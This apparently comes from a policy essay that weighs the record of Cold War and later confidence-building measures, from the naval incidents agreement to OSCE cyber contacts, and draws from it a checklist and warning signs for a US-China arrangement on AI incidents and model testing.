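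Commonly cited estimates put serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. That fall is too large to be due to chance. Better relations may explain some of the early improvement, but they cannot easily explain why incidents were still less frequent in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again. The agreement therefore probably helped, though the figures depend on what each navy chose to record. It did not settle political disputes, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

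The agreement worked without requiring either navy to think well of the other. Both wanted to avoid losing ships and sailors by accident, and officers could see at once whether the other side had followed the rules. Governments have a similar common interest in avoiding AI incidents, but they often cannot see at once what an AI agent did or who sent it.

The yearly declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on in 1986 have a weaker record. They cover subjects such as laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Fewer than half of the members filed them until the early 2020s, when roughly 100 of more than 180 did.

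Even if every state filed its declarations, that would not show whether the declarations had made anyone safer. The Soviet Union filed them from 1987 while it ran a vast secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A missing declaration does not necessarily mean that a state is hiding something, because a small health ministry may lack the staff to file one. The declarations can still help experts to spot gaps and ask questions.

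Cyber measures are newer. OSCE members agreed on a first set in 2013, including national contact points and regular meetings of experts, and added more in 2016. The UN opened a worldwide directory of contacts in 2024, and more than 100 states had joined within about a year. The directory's managers periodically send test messages to check that the contact details still work. Puscas notes that UN members have also proposed simulations in which officials practise using the directory.

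A successful test of these contacts shows that someone is there to answer, but not that the state will restrain its hackers. Russia had already joined the OSCE's cyber measures when the NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and damaged companies around the world. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. Nobody can say whether the contacts prevented other attacks or misunderstandings, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

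### Do the measures work only when relations are already improving?

In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), Marie-France Desjardins argues that advocates had oversold these measures. In her view, they take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between states and are just as likely to fail, but produce far fewer substantial results. The Stimson Center's *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (1998) reports that she also criticised specialists for relabelling many ordinary state initiatives as confidence-building. Such relabelling would make the measures look more successful than they are, since friendly governments take many friendly steps anyway.

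A stronger version of the criticism is that the measures work only where relations are already improving. Lachowski and Rotfeld, who generally admire the European measures, come close to this view. They call confidence a "fair-weather" feature and treat the measures as part of the outcome of wider cooperation, not its cause. They also list six conditions that helped in Europe: few parties, a stable balance, no deep historical hatred, fear of accidental war, a permanent forum, and some shared values. On frontier AI, the United States and China meet the first condition, few parties, and perhaps a weaker form of the fourth, fear of accidental war. Their forum is new, and AI is changing the balance between them.

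Defenders can reply that the measures sometimes came before relations improved. Talks on cutting conventional forces in Europe lasted from 1973 to 1987 and ended without success, while confidence-building continued and prepared the ground for larger steps. Lachowski (2004) credits the measures with "a real part in easing tension" during the Cold War, but their effect is hard to separate from the effects of nuclear deterrence or new leaders.

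The western Balkans are a harder case for the critics. After the Bosnian war, former enemies accepted inspections and limits on weapons under the Dayton peace agreement. The OSCE supervised the system at first, but the four states involved now run it themselves and take turns chairing it, according to SWP. The measures did not create the peace, which came first and had foreign troops protecting it, but they lasted after much of the outside supervision had gone.

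The criticism seems right about intentions but too broad about accidents. Inspections did not make Moscow and NATO trust each other for long, but rules for ships appear to have reduced dangerous encounters even when relations were bad. An incident channel for AI has a better chance of success if officials judge it by whether it reduces accidents. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends using the Vienna Document as a model for measures on military AI. Measures based on it should also take account of its loopholes and of past refusals under it.

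### A checklist for an AI arrangement

A UN expert group on outer space suggested in 2013 that states ask who will carry out a trust-building measure, what they will do, when and why, as well as who will be able to confirm that they did it, and how. Governments should answer these questions before an AI arrangement starts. They should also record how long warnings take at that point, so that they can compare later results with it.

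1. Hold a drill at least once a year. Give one developer an invented incident and time each step until the rival's desk replies. At least one drill should start without warning on a holiday or at night.
2. Time the desks' daily test messages. A desk that answered only 90% of messages on time would have about a 4% chance of answering 30 in a row, so a perfect month is good evidence of a working line. It cannot show that officials will answer during a crisis, as Chinese officials have sometimes declined to do.
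3. Publish a yearly count of notices, tests and late replies. It need not describe any incident. The OSCE introduced a digital reporting tool in 2024 that makes mistakes easier to see, and SWP's interviewees said states had become more careful about what they reported.
4. Appoint a reviewer with no stake in the result. Both governments should approve the choice, but neither they nor the developers should be able to dismiss the reviewer or edit the conclusions. A neutral state could pay.
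5. Set a date on which the arrangement ends unless both sides renew it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention dropped one of their declarations, on contacts between scientists, only in 2011. Two years would suit AI better. The emergency line should be exempt, so that neither side can threaten to let it lapse during a quarrel.

### Signs of failure

An arrangement probably now serves mainly as publicity if leaders keep announcing it while the desks exchange only tests. Another sign is a yearly report that counts meetings but not late warnings. A quiet year may only mean that there were no serious incidents, so before concluding that the arrangement has failed, the reviewer should check whether any came to light elsewhere.

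Testers who depend on the company they test are harder to spot. UK AISI and METR both rely on developers' cooperation, but that does not prove either has softened a finding. Huawei paid for the British centre that inspected its products, yet the centre's overseers still published damaging reports. Dependence is more worrying when a tester stops publishing unwelcome results, or loses access soon after publishing one.

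Government testing can also make both sides careless. A developer may cut its own checks because a government tests the model, while the government may relax its testing because it trusts the developer. If each caught 90% of dangerous flaws and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss 1%. If each caught only 65%, together they would miss about 12%, more than the 10% that one careful tester would miss alone.

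A ministry could make the same mistake by putting off securing its networks because a rival government had promised to warn it. Reviewers can check for this by comparing what developers and ministries spent on their own testing and monitoring before and after the arrangement began.
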